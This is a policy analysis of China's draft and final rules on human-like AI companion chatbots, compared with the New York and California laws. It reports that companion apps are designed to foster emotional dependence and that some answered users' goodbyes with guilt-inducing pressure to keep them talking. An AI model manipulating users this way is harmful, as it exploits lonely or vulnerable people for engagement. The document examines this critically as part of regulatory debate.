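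This overlap is the main weakness of the speech argument. Even without the CAC's draft, a virtual girlfriend that called for the overthrow of the Party would have broken the 2023 measures, and its provider would have been responsible for what it said, so the government did not need a new regulation to suppress such speech. An interest in controlling speech also does not explain why the government wrote rules on break reminders or on users who want to leave. Singer and Sheehan accordingly see the draft as moving well beyond content controls to address a wider range of social risks.

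The training-data clause is the best evidence for reading the draft as political control. The TC260 standard covers what companies should keep out of their data. Article 10 also requires the data to be consistent with the core socialist values and reflect "excellent traditional Chinese culture". Geopolitechs expects companies to have great difficulty turning this into compliance measures. Read literally, the clause would make little sense for a dataset of computer code or medical advice, and it fits awkwardly with the same article's call for more diverse data. The CAC might treat it as a formality, but it could also use it to influence the opinions and manners that millions of AI companions express, which would go further than removing forbidden answers.

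A critic could add that companions make political speech more sensitive, because people may give more weight to an opinion from a character they have talked to every night for a year than to the same opinion from a search engine. Article 7 binds users as well as providers, so its bans cover what someone asks a chatbot to write in a private conversation. The 2023 measures covered users too, but companion apps attract more intimate conversations. The government evidently still cared about political content when it finished the rules, since the final measures explicitly ban material on separatism and overthrowing state power, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

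The draft's safety assessment gives speech a smaller place. Article 22 asks providers to report on how they have carried out Articles 8 to 20, a range that begins just after the list of banned content. Political material still comes into the assessment through Article 8, on content management, and Article 10. (The range also leaves out the bans on emotional manipulation, which are in Article 7 too, so the drafters may not have meant anything by it.)

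### Surveillance

The draft contains more new material to support the surveillance argument. Under the earlier rules, companies mostly had to check what their chatbots produced. The draft also requires them to assess users' emotions, degree of dependence and likely age. Articles 11 and 12 make this conditional on protecting users' privacy but give no method for assessing someone's emotional state without analysing what they say in confidence. *China restringe chatbots que simulam namoros e amizades virtuais* (Antonelli, 2026), a Brazilian article from October, still presented surveillance alongside emotional harm as a subject of expert discussion.

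Whether this amounts to state surveillance depends on where the information goes. The table follows each kind through the draft.

| Information | Requirement | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| A user's emotions and dependence | Assessment (Article 11) | The provider |
| Emergency contacts of minors and elderly users | Collection at sign-up (Article 11) | The provider |
| A user's stated intention of suicide or self-harm | Human takeover and a call for help (Article 11) | The provider's staff, and the guardian or emergency contact |
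| A minor's use of the service | Safety alerts and summaries (Article 12) | The guardian |
| Network logs | Retention under existing law (Article 9) | The provider |
| Users' numbers, ages and hours of use, and procedures for high-risk cases | Safety assessment (Articles 21 and 22) | The provincial cyberspace office |
| Users who present a major safety risk | Preservation of records and a report (Article 23) | The provider keeps the records and reports to the authorities |
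| Material relevant to an inspection | Audits, cooperation and assistance (Articles 26 and 28) | The authorities |

Under the draft, most of the intimate information about a user stays with the company or goes to the user's family. No article requires providers to routinely send the government a list of lonely or addicted users, and the assessment reports sent to provincial offices mainly describe groups of users and company procedures. The draft's rules on consent and deletion also limit what companies may do with conversations.

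Article 23, which requires providers to report users who present a major safety risk, is the clearest way for an individual conversation to reach the state. Article 14 of the 2023 measures imposed a similar duty, but it applied to users who were doing something illegal. The draft replaces illegal activity with "major safety risk", which it does not define, and the Chinese word for "safety" also means "security". A provider could reasonably report a user who is planning an attack, but it might also report one who talks about suicide or uses an AI companion to help organise a protest. The draft does not specify what the report must contain or whether the provider has to tell the user.

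Inspections are another route, because provincial offices can audit a company on its premises and the company must give them the necessary support. The consent rule in Article 14 offers limited protection because it exempts cases where the law provides otherwise. The 2023 measures require people involved in inspections to keep personal information confidential. The draft has no equivalent clause, though China's general privacy law would still apply.

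The surveillance argument is therefore strongest as a claim about what companies would have to know about their users. A provider that assesses dependence may well keep a record of the results, if only to show an inspector that it did the assessment. Anyone with legal access to that record could learn both what a user had typed and how unstable the company thought the user was. The draft would probably lead companies to produce information that the state could later request, though it does not order a state database of emotions.

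Surveillance by the company can also do harm even if no official ever sees the conversation. Singer and Sheehan cite Daum's warning that human takeover could make the situation worse for a suicidal person, because a stranger would suddenly appear in a conversation the person thought was private.

### Marriage and birth rates

The social-order argument became prominent in July 2026, when the final measures took effect. The *Wall Street Journal* connected them to China's shrinking population, and Compton (2026) retold its story for Fox Business in *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens*. A Chinese technology site then reprinted the Fox version as *China targets chatbot romances as population crisis deepens* (2026). In the reprint, Sheehan says that the authorities dislike the idea of many people having deep relationships with chatbots "that could take them out of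 the marriage market". Several of the headlines on this theme are therefore based on a single report.

The population figures make the idea plausible. The News International's *China targets AI companion chatbots as birth rates crisis deepens* (2026) notes that China's population fell for the fourth year running in 2025, to 1.405 billion. AI companions can hardly have started the decline, since it began in 2022 and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. But a government already worried about marriage might well not want an attractive substitute for it.

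Evidence that officials had this aim is weaker. Slashdot's *Chinese Government Fears AI Might Replace Human Intimacy* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report from August, attributes the worry about marriage to officials as a group. Sheehan knows Chinese AI policy well, but his remark is an outsider's account of what the authorities think. When he and Singer explained the draft in February, they wrote about internet addiction and suicide and did not mention marriage or births.

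The draft does not mention them either, and neither does Geopolitechs' summary of Li Qiangzhi's reasons for it, although Li did warn of withdrawal from real social life. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), the state news agency's report on the day the final measures took effect, also emphasises emotional dependence and the loss of social connection. It cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI, not to real people. That is a worry about social order in a broad sense, but it concerns children's friendships rather than birth rates.

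The closest official support is in TC260's safety framework of September 2025, which has a passage on how AI could upset conventional views on childbirth next to its warning about emotional dependence on human-like products. The committee therefore had both subjects in mind three months before the draft, but this does not show that the CAC wrote the companion rules to raise the birth rate.

The provisions fit this motive poorly. The draft is strictest about minors and the elderly, the age groups least likely to have children in the next few years. Under the draft, a 30-year-old could keep a virtual boyfriend indefinitely and dismiss a reminder every two hours. A government that mainly wanted this user to marry would presumably have gone further. But the bans on damaging users' relationships and on designing a product to replace social contact do cover adults, and officials could enforce them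 to encourage marriage. These bans would also protect a user's friendships or existing marriage.

In one of the bluntest versions of the social-order argument, a reader commenting on Geopolitechs' article claims that Beijing sees virtual girlfriends as "Digital Opium" and wants people to return to productive work. The commenter cites no official source and was promoting their own theory about China. Still, Beijing may be concerned about social cohesion for reasons that have little to do with births, and parts of the draft fit that explanation better than one based on births.

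### Social values as protection

Chinese defenders of the draft openly support a role for the state in people's relationships with AI. According to Geopolitechs, Li said in the official explanation that the rules should help build a "warmer" society in which people and AI live in harmony. The technology site techdatorom (2025) also mentions a commentary Lin Wei wrote for the CAC. Xin Yanyan, an academic at Fudan University, makes the fullest argument in a comparison of Chinese and American rules, published in a law journal in 2026 and funded by a national social science programme.

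Xin calls the American approach "procedural defence". The New York and California laws treat a chatbot as a neutral tool and its user as a rational adult. They require procedures such as disclosure and crisis referrals, but otherwise leave the relationship to the user. Xin objects that this approach ignores how much weaker the user is than the company. The secrets people share with a chatbot reveal what upsets or comforts them, and a company can use this to keep them talking. Xin cites a Harvard Business School study in which companion apps responded to users' goodbyes with guilt-inducing messages or emotional pressure. Users often kept chatting out of politeness.

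Some of Xin's best evidence for this view comes from the history of California's law. The first version of the bill, from January 2025, would have required companies to take reasonable steps to avoid rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals, a technique that encourages compulsive use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of chatbot addiction to justify government intervention, and legislators removed the clause. They also dropped independent audits after business groups opposed them. American courts have treated computer code and platforms' editorial choices as protected speech, which makes rules on chatbot design harder to write. In Xin's view, the law left users without protections that legislators themselves had proposed.

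Xin contrasts this with a Chinese model that treats users as members of families and communities. The draft is meant to build social values into a chatbot from the start, through its training data and design, and to bring in relatives when someone is in danger. Xin connects this to "value sensitive design", an established approach in which engineers consider human values while building a technology. In this view, a rule against replacing social contact protects users from a loss they may not notice.

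Xin's defence of the emotional provisions is reasonable, but it hardly addresses the speech argument. Xin describes the political bans in Article 7 only as familiar content from older internet rules, and quotes the items on manipulation, self-harm and secrets. Xin also quotes Article 10 on cleaning and labelling training data, but not its clause on the core socialist values. Under the draft, the Communist Party partly decides which values a companion should have, because the CAC uses the party's official list. A critic could agree that chatbots should not isolate people and still object to the party having that role.

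Xin's comparison of enforcement raises a similar problem. California lets users who have suffered actual harm sue for damages, with a minimum of $1,000 per violation. New York gives enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day. The Chinese draft relies on regulators, who review companies' reports and can summon managers or suspend a service. It requires companies to handle complaints but creates no new right to sue. Users whose provider watches them too closely or reports them without good reason would therefore depend largely on the company for a remedy, or on the same authorities that asked it to watch them.

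Xin acknowledges part of this difficulty in the paper's conclusion, conceding that people's values differ and may conflict, and that providers who share responsibility for users' welfare will inevitably have to watch them and intervene. In a journal interview that Fudan University republished in August 2026, after the final measures had taken effect, Xin still listed the proper limits of such intervention among the questions that needed an answer.

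## The January 2026 argument that the draft gets chatbot design right

Some commentators disliked the draft's politics but admired its technical requirements. Javaid Iqbal Sofi, a public policy researcher at Virginia Tech, made the fullest case for this view in *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design*, published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press on 26 January 2026, the day after the consultation closed. Sofi (2026) argued that the United States should not copy the draft wholesale, but that its technical requirements address problems American regulators had not seriously tackled.

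Policy Circle's *AI regulation*, an Indian commentary written within days of the draft's release, had already praised the rules for covering how AI interacts with users as well as what it outputs, and recommended studying the approach without copying China's politics. Sofi's essay is easier to test because it names specific mechanisms and compares them with American law.

### Dependence as the product working as intended

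Sofi starts with how companies make money from companion chatbots. They judge a chatbot by how long users stay and whether they come back, so a three-hour conversation at two in the morning looks like a success. When a lonely teenager grows attached to a character that remembers personal details and simulates empathy, the product is working as its makers intended. On this view, a company cannot simply fix dependence like a software bug, because it sells that attachment.

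Sofi cites no company's internal metrics, so the premise rests on incentives, but it is plausible. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that companies that reward time spent, message volume and return visits end up with chatbots that flatter users and agree with them too readily. But a company can aim for engagement without aiming for dependence, even if dependence is a foreseeable result. The difference would matter under Article 9 of the draft, which bans addiction and dependence as design goals, because a company could answer that it only wanted people to enjoy the app.

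Sofi writes that American platforms rely on pattern matching to respond to users in crisis. If the software recognises something in a message as self-harm, the chatbot sends a standard reply with a link to 988, the national crisis line.

Sofi sees two ways for the filter to fail. Someone who wants to avoid it can describe their distress in words it doesn't recognise. The second failure, which he considers more fundamental, is in what the chatbot wrote before the filter was triggered. Companion chatbots validate and agree, whereas therapists handling a crisis tell the client plainly not to act and challenge distorted thinking. If a chatbot has spent a month agreeing with a user that nobody understands him, it has probably done damage that giving him a phone number will not undo.

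Character.AI, the platform in the Setzer case, banned under-18s in October 2025. Sofi calls this liability management because adults still use a product with the same design and can be just as vulnerable.

### The three mechanisms he praises

Sofi credits the draft with three things that "no US proposal appears to have attempted". He likes the reminder after two hours of continuous use partly because it is easy to build, since a timer doesn't need to analyse what anyone has written. He also thinks it targets the core of the business model, because a companion app is most valuable when sessions are long. But his name for it, a "circuit breaker", overstates what the rule does, because an adult can dismiss the prompt and carry on talking.

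Sofi writes that providers must involve human moderators when their systems detect language about suicide or self-harm. The draft sets a higher threshold for this and requires only prepared replies to less explicit signs of danger. But he is right that the draft gives providers a duty of care (an obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm) and expects them to hire people to carry it out. He concedes that software will struggle to tell real distress from a remark like "I'm dying of embarrassment", and that an emergency call to someone who is fine can also do harm.

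Sofi uses "data quarantine" for the rule that companies need separate consent before they train models on users' conversations. He reasons that people confide in these chatbots, so the records deserve protection comparable to that of medical files. This name is also too strong, because companies can still train on the conversations of anyone who consents. And the rule would not stop a company from pursuing engagement, because the company could tune its product using session lengths and return visits without training a model on any conversations.

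The mechanisms fit Sofi's diagnosis less well than he suggests. Human takeover depends on the same kind of detection as the hotline message, so no moderator steps in if the software misses a disguised cry for help. If the chatbot has been agreeing with a despairing user for weeks, a moderator steps in only after those weeks have passed. Takeover improves the response to a crisis the software has already recognised, but it solves neither of the failures he describes.

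Other parts of the draft address his premise more directly. Article 7 bans emotional manipulation, Article 9 covers design goals, and Article 18 bars companies from obstructing users who want to leave. Sofi discusses none of them. Perhaps he preferred requirements an inspector could check, since confirming that a timer works is much easier than proving what a company intended.

### SB 243 and New York's companion law

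Sofi's claim about American proposals is easiest to check against two state laws he mentions. One of them, SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), covers any AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer service bots, simple voice assistants and video game characters that can talk only about the game.

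The New York definition, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, depends more on design. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The law joins these three features with "and", so a chatbot that never raises the user's feelings first seems to fall outside it. New York also excludes systems that companies primarily design and market for research, technical help or efficiency. A general assistant such as ChatGPT therefore has a better argument for exemption in New York than in California, where the definition depends on capability.

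| | China's draft | California's SB 243 | New York's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users it is an AI | Everyone, including at first use and each new login | Anyone the chatbot could mislead, and every known minor | Everyone, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) |
| Timed notice | Everyone after two hours: take a break | Known minors every three hours: take a break, and this is an AI | Everyone every three hours: this is not a human |
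| Suicide and self-harm | Prepared replies, then human takeover and a call to a guardian or emergency contact | A published protocol and referral to crisis services | Detection and referral to crisis services |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent | No rule | No rule |
| Enforcement | Regulators' orders and suspensions | Lawsuits by people who suffer injury | Lawsuits by the attorney general |

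In California, operators may not offer a companion chatbot without a suicide protocol, which protects users of all ages. The protocol must prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and refer users to help. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they made and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports must not identify anyone.

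SB 243 bears on the first of Sofi's failures because it requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The law firm ZwillGen takes this as a sign that simple keyword filtering will not be enough. The statute doesn't define those methods, so the requirement's effect will depend on enforcement.

New York's duty is looser. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), operators must make "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a service such as 988. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* points out that operators don't have to report anything. Under the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), operators need only state, in speech or writing, that the user isn't communicating with a human. They don't have to suggest a break.

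The state government nevertheless presented this notice as an interruption, listing the three-hour notices under the heading "Interrupt extended use" in a press release that Flack Broadcasting republished as *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. Both state laws were already in force when Sofi wrote, so his claim is wrong about interruption. The draft added a shorter interval and a suggestion that adults, too, should take a break.

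He was more accurate about the other two mechanisms, because neither state law requires a human to join a conversation or restricts training on what users say.

Californian legislators had also tried to regulate engagement itself, through the clause on unpredictable rewards that Xin describes. The version of SB 243 that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed would also have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging people to use them more. Every user, not just minors, would have been reminded every three hours that the companion was artificial. A July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly lists a psychiatrists' association among the supporters and the trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association among the opponents. The bill as amended that month still targeted engagement-maximising strategies that manipulate users emotionally,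 according to the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), but the final text has no such clause. The legislature had thus considered, but not passed, a measure closer to Sofi's main concern than the two-hour timer.

Sofi makes a plainer mistake when he lists SB 1047 beside SB 243 as a law for companion chatbots. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024, addressed catastrophes that the most powerful AI models might cause, such as attacks on infrastructure. He may have been thinking of AB 1064, a bill on children and companion chatbots. Bloomberg Law's *Children Safety Restrictions on AI Chatbots Passed in California* (2025) reported that AB 1064 cleared the legislature alongside SB 243.

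### American law after the essay

The comparison soon became outdated. New York senators introduced a second companion bill on 27 January, the day after Sofi's essay appeared. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), prohibits twelve "unsafe" features for users under 18. Chatbots may not flatter minors, ask them unprompted questions about their feelings, imply a personal relationship with them, encourage them to keep secrets, or produce output that puts engagement ahead of safety guardrails.

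Another of the twelve bars a chatbot from using personal or health information that a minor disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The draft's consent rule covers training but does not limit what the chatbot can remember. The New York rule probably matters more for a child who is becoming attached to a character.

New York's new law also extends beyond companion apps to almost any generative AI that converses with users, apart from narrow business and technical tools. Operators will be able to offer the banned features, including virtual partners, only after checking that the user is an adult. They must offer more than one way to prove age, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator.

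*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit. Gluck sees states moving beyond disclosure and crisis protocols to the design of chatbots, which is the step Sofi said they had not taken. She also warns that several of the banned categories are broad or undefined, so it's hard to tell ordinary responsiveness from a violation. If a tutor chatbot tells a child "great question", for example, that might count as flattery.

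California also went further with SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law, which OpenAI supported, sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The parental alert resembles the draft's rule on contacting guardians, but the law has no equivalent of the draft's human takeover. On interaction design, the draft now goes further than these two states mostly in protecting adults.

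### A study of ordinary chatbot use

Sofi cites no trial of any of the three mechanisms. He treats their effectiveness as an open question that China's experience would help answer. Research on how dependence develops, though, gives some idea of what a two-hour reminder could catch.

Shi and colleagues describe a study, conducted with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers assigned them to personal, open-ended or non-personal topics. Participants said before and after the 28 days whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

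In the personal group, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. In the open-ended group, the fall was 5.4% and the rise was 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed in the non-personal group, which suggests that the subject of the conversations mattered, not just contact with a chatbot.

These people spent about two hours and twenty minutes with the chatbot over the month, or five minutes a day. The draft's reminder would never have appeared, because it counts continuous hours. If preferences can shift this much with so little use, the rule will miss part of the problem, though it may still help the heaviest users.

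Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their study measured stated preferences rather than behaviour. Someone who would rather confide in an AI also isn't necessarily dependent on it. Some participants may simply have discovered that the chatbot was useful.

The result also complicates Sofi's premise, because the shift occurred with a general assistant that had no companion character and no instruction to give emotional support, though engagement incentives may have shaped that model too. Shi and colleagues argue that people often end up getting emotional support from AI while using it for something else, such as help with a tense email. They cite a US survey in which around 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support, and company reports in which such exchanges made up about 3% of all interactions.

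They conclude that regulators should look at how a person's habits change over months rather than at single sessions, and should include general-purpose chatbots. Their proposals include a notice when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support and a limit on how much the chatbot remembers between emotionally supportive conversations. The closest provision in China's draft is Article 11's assessment of each user's dependence, which is the part Sofi least wants to import.

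### What he would leave out

Sofi objects briefly to the political clauses. He writes that content controls based on core socialist values and national security would likely be unconstitutional in the United States, and he does not defend them on other grounds.

Sofi thinks the draft's requirement to continuously assess users' emotions and dependence would raise surveillance concerns. Policy Circle views the requirement more favourably, arguing that providers will collect less personal information because they must protect it while making these assessments. That seems optimistic, because a company would have to know a lot about its users to assess them.

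His third reason is the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, including the right not to speak. Sofi notes that courts generally uphold product safety rules, but a rule dictating how a chatbot responds to what a user writes could face a challenge. His example is a requirement to stop giving empathetic replies when the system detects distress. The draft's prepared replies are meant to comfort the user, but an American court might also object to a script that the government requires.

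Sofi did not expect the same trouble for break reminders, but a recent ruling suggests he should have considered it. In *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge William Martínez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado blocked a state social media law before it took effect. Platforms could comply with the law by showing minors a pop-up when they had used the platform for an hour in a day or were using it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and repeating it at least every thirty minutes. The pop-up had to explain how social media affects the developing brain and young people's health.

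The judge accepted that Colorado had a compelling interest in protecting children. He applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and found that the state had probably not chosen the least restrictive way to pursue that interest. The state argued that companies could choose their own wording, but the judge objected to their having to speak at all.

A chatbot notice differs partly because "You are not talking to a human" is a plain fact about the product, while the health effects of social media are in dispute. Advice to take a break falls somewhere between the two. Still, the judge's reasoning gives companies an argument against even short reminders. In *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech*, Calvert (2026) treats the decision as a lesson about the right not to speak.

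Another court suspended Virginia's time limit on social media for under-16s in February 2026, according to *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit* (Kalau, 2026). NetChoice, the trade association behind both challenges, sued New York in November over mandatory warnings on social media. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) presents the warnings as forcing websites to speak for the state. These cases are about platforms that carry other people's posts, and the courts could treat a chatbot's own output differently. The Colorado and Virginia rulings are also preliminary.

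The precedent Sofi does cite may be a bigger obstacle than he realises. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a California law that required online businesses to write reports on the risks their services posed to children, plan how to reduce them and give the reports to the attorney general on request. Sofi notes that the court found requirements to assess and restrict content likely unconstitutional. The Chinese draft's safety assessment is a broader version of California's requirement, so American states might find it easier to adopt the draft's timer than its safety assessment. California has nevertheless passed a similar requirement for chatbots. Levy reports that legislation signed in September 2026 requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and undergo independent audits.

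### His American alternatives

Sofi proposes three ways to pursue the draft's aims under American law. One is a crisis standard, under which regulators would set out what a company must do once it detects crisis language, without requiring it to assess every user's state of mind. This is less intrusive than the draft and focuses on documented harms. But software would still have to scan every message for signs of crisis, and the standard would apply only after the software detects them. It would leave the two failures Sofi identifies mostly unaddressed.

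His proposal on data is more ambitious. Sofi would place duties similar to a fiduciary's on any platform that accumulates personal information through sustained conversations. A fiduciary is legally required to act in another person's interest, as a financial adviser is when managing a client's savings. The platform could not sell advertisers what a user had confided, or use it to train more manipulative models or increase engagement at the user's expense.

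This would in one respect be stricter than the Chinese draft, which permits training with consent. It also comes closest to his premise, because it addresses the company's motive for keeping people talking. But a user's interest is hard to determine. A widower who talks to a chatbot for three hours every evening may be avoiding his friends or may have none, and a court would have to decide whether the company had served him badly.

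The essay's last proposal is that companies voluntarily adopt break reminders and session limits, perhaps in return for protection from lawsuits. This fits poorly with the rest of the essay. If long sessions are the core of the business, few companies will shorten them without pressure, and Sofi complains that lobbying has steered American policy towards voluntary compliance. He also points to Character.AI's safety changes as evidence that litigation can produce reform. Legal protection would remove some of the pressure from lawsuits, so a legislature would have to make the required limits strict enough to justify it.

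Along with the Constitution, Sofi cites a December 2025 executive order as a reason for the lack of American rules. In it, President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge certain state AI laws and tied some federal funding to whether states enforce "onerous" ones. The states have kept legislating despite the order.

### Liability and prescription

Singer and Sheehan attribute the difference between the two countries more to method than to a lack of American ambition. On self-harm, California relies largely on transparency and users' right to sue. A company can choose how to reduce the risk, but it may have to pay damages if it fails. China prescribes the safeguards in advance and leaves enforcement to the CAC, and Singer and Sheehan expected China's technical standards to make the rules even more prescriptive. They note that neither model has been tested at scale.

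The contrast fits California better than New York. SB 243 lets injured users sue for damages and legal fees. According to National Law Review's *New York Enacts Legislation Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and AI Companions*, New York's 2025 law gives users no such right and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Its requirement of a fixed notice every three hours, enforced by a public official, is already a mild form of prescription.

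New York's second law moves the state much further in that direction. It bars companies from offering minors a list of features, lets the attorney general add to the list, and allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The attorney general can also ask a court to order the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. California's SB 1119 combines time limits with liability for companies that fail to act. For minors, at least, the two states now use both methods.

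Singer and Sheehan suggest that liability may work best for continuing harms to individuals, and prescriptive rules for larger-scale threats. Emotional dependence seems to be the first kind, which would favour California's approach over China's. But the usefulness of a right to sue depends on what duties the law imposes, and no clause in SB 243 forbids a company to encourage an adult to give up his friends for a chatbot. An adult in California who had gradually done so would have to rely on general consumer or product liability law, and prove that the chatbot caused the loss.

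## Objections from companies and legal scholars during the consultation

Most of the criticism published in China was about cost and drafting, and much of it came from people who accepted the draft's purpose. Chen He, who manages data compliance at a large Chinese securities firm and comments on data law on WeChat, agreed that human-like AI was a high-risk area. But he thought the draft imposed "very high compliance obligations" and expected AI companies to object collectively.

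Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translated Chen's commentary for his newsletter, ChinAI, and introduced it in *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*. In Ding's translation, Chen's title calls the big technology firms "sleepless".

### Consent to train on conversations

Chen's main example was Article 15, which would have required companies to get separate consent from users before training on their conversations. Existing practice was to let users opt out, through a setting that could be up to four clicks away.

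Both rules let users refuse, but only an opt-out lets the company train on the conversations of people who never make a choice. Suppose an app has 10 million users and only 5% ever change a privacy setting. The company could use the conversations of 9.5 million people with an opt-out, but only 500,000 if users had to opt in through the same setting.

A company would probably use a pop-up to ask users directly for permission to use their data. Chen showed readers the opt-out screen of Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, and asked whether they would let ByteDance use their data if the same request appeared as soon as they opened the app. He evidently expected most to refuse.

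The example also supports the regulator's case. If most people would refuse when asked plainly, the opt-out system gives companies data that users would not knowingly hand over. The CAC could reasonably have seen that as the reason for Article 15.

Chen objected that good training data is already scarce and that companies rely on users' reactions to fine-tune a model, or adjust it with further training. A user who rephrases a question three times shows the developer where the model failed, information that no book or web page contains. Geopolitechs, whose author is, according to Ding, an analyst at a big Chinese technology company, made the same argument in nearly the same words. One may have drawn on the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent arguments would be.

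Observers outside the industry also expected the draft to have a large effect. CADE's *China moves to tighten rules on using chat logs to train AI* predicted that it would significantly limit training on chat logs. Singer and Sheehan called the switch to opt-in "a major blow" to companies.

But none of these critics gives a figure for how many users would consent, and Geopolitechs' prediction that such data would become almost impossible to obtain seems too strong. People who have spent months building up a character might well consent if the company told them their data would improve the character's replies, which Article 15 doesn't prohibit.

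### MiniMax and the timing of the draft

The draft came at an awkward time for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies that had filed that month to list their shares in Hong Kong. According to CNBC's *China to crack down on AI chatbots around suicide, gambling*, MiniMax earned more than a third of its revenue in the first three quarters of 2025 from Talkie, an app for chatting with virtual characters, and its Chinese version, Xingye. The two apps together averaged over 20 million monthly users, far above the 100,000 at which the draft required a security assessment.

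That figure overstates how much of MiniMax's income the draft could affect, because the draft applied to Xingye but not to Talkie's users abroad. CNBC does not give separate revenue figures for the two apps.

The consent rule would also have affected this income only indirectly, by making it harder to improve the characters. Other provisions would have affected it more directly, such as guardians' power to block a child's spending and the ban on designing a product to cause dependence. Prospective shareholders had to guess how strictly the CAC would apply these provisions and how the consultation might change them.

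It was unclear how much the draft would affect a company like Z.ai, because that depended on whether an ordinary AI assistant counted as a human-like interactive service. Z.ai did not disclose its monthly users, but said its technology "empowered" around 80 million devices, including phones, computers and cars. Neither company answered CNBC's questions about the effect on its listing.

### What counts as an emotional interaction

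Singer and Sheehan read the draft broadly, starting from the two conditions in Article 2. They point out that nearly every public chatbot could be described as simulating a human personality, and that most will interact emotionally with a user who prompts them to. They also note that some articles place extra duties on "emotional companionship services", which would be odd if the whole draft applied only to companions.

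Law firms differed in how they described the draft's scope. The King & Wood Mallesons summary that CTILS published lists emotional companionship, AI companions and role-playing dialogue as examples of what the draft covers. Mayer Brown (2026) wrote more generally of duties on "providers of interactive AI services". Four days after the draft appeared, 贾 and 龙 of Han Kun asked whether it excluded exchanges that only convey knowledge. Headlines such as Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Rules to Regulate AI ‘Boyfriends’ and ‘Girlfriends’* presented the draft more narrowly, as a measure about virtual partners.

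Geopolitechs considered some borderline cases. A virtual pet might count if it offered continuing, emotionally oriented interaction, but not if it only provided simple companionship or reacted to commands. Whether a character that teaches spoken English counted would probably depend on its purpose, its design and how deep its relationship with the user became. Geopolitechs suggested that any future marketplace for such characters might need a separate label for emotional interaction.

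How much the consent rule would burden companies also depended on how broadly the definition was read. Chen's example involves Doubao, a general assistant, so it applies only if the definition is read broadly. Companies would then need separate consent for the conversations they use to improve their most important models.

Singer and Sheehan doubted that the CAC would put all these duties on every chatbot. They thought Chinese AI companies already carried perhaps the heaviest compliance burden in the world, and that regulators had spent three years streamlining the process to avoid harming the industry. In their view, China's rapid progress in AI despite that burden had probably made officials bolder, but not bold enough to impose such broad requirements.

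In an article published after the final measures, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 argue that a vague definition could cover low-risk services such as customer support, government enquiries and teaching software. Companies would then pay for compliance that protects nobody, and officials would have less time for products that do cause dependence.

### Hong Yanqing's test

One way to narrow the scope without limiting it to companion apps is to regulate a kind of behaviour. Any chatbot would then come under the rules when a conversation became emotional, and a technical standard would define when that happened. Singer and Sheehan describe a detailed proposal by Hong Yanqing, an influential Chinese legal scholar who belongs to TC260 and often takes part in drafting its standards. Hong's test has three conditions:

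1. The AI system can recognise emotions, and this function is active.
2. The results of that recognition affect what the system produces.
3. The model shows a "structured empathetic style".

A dialogue that meets any two of them is an emotional interaction.

A tenant might ask a general assistant to rewrite an email to her landlord and mention that the dispute is keeping her awake. The assistant might say it is sorry to hear that and rewrite the email. If it has no emotion recognition function, it meets neither of the first two conditions. A single sympathetic phrase is hardly a structured style either, so the rules would not apply.

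Suppose she tells a virtual boyfriend about the same dispute. The app classifies her message as anxious and gives the character a gentler tone. The character comforts her, asks how she slept and promises to check on her tomorrow, following a pattern the company designed for such moments. This conversation meets all three conditions.

The result for the assistant depends on a narrow meaning of "emotion recognition". A language model can respond to the tenant's worry without a separate emotion detector, because it can pick up that worry from her words, like everything else in the message. If that counts as recognition, the assistant meets the first condition, and its expression of sympathy meets the second. The tenant's email would then be a regulated emotional interaction, and the test would again cover nearly every chatbot.

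The conditions also overlap. Emotion recognition must be active to affect the output, so any system that meets the second condition also meets the first. The empathetic style therefore matters only when a system detects emotions but does not use the result. A virtual girlfriend that told every user she had missed him, whatever his mood, would meet only the third condition and fall outside the rules, although such messages could well encourage dependence.

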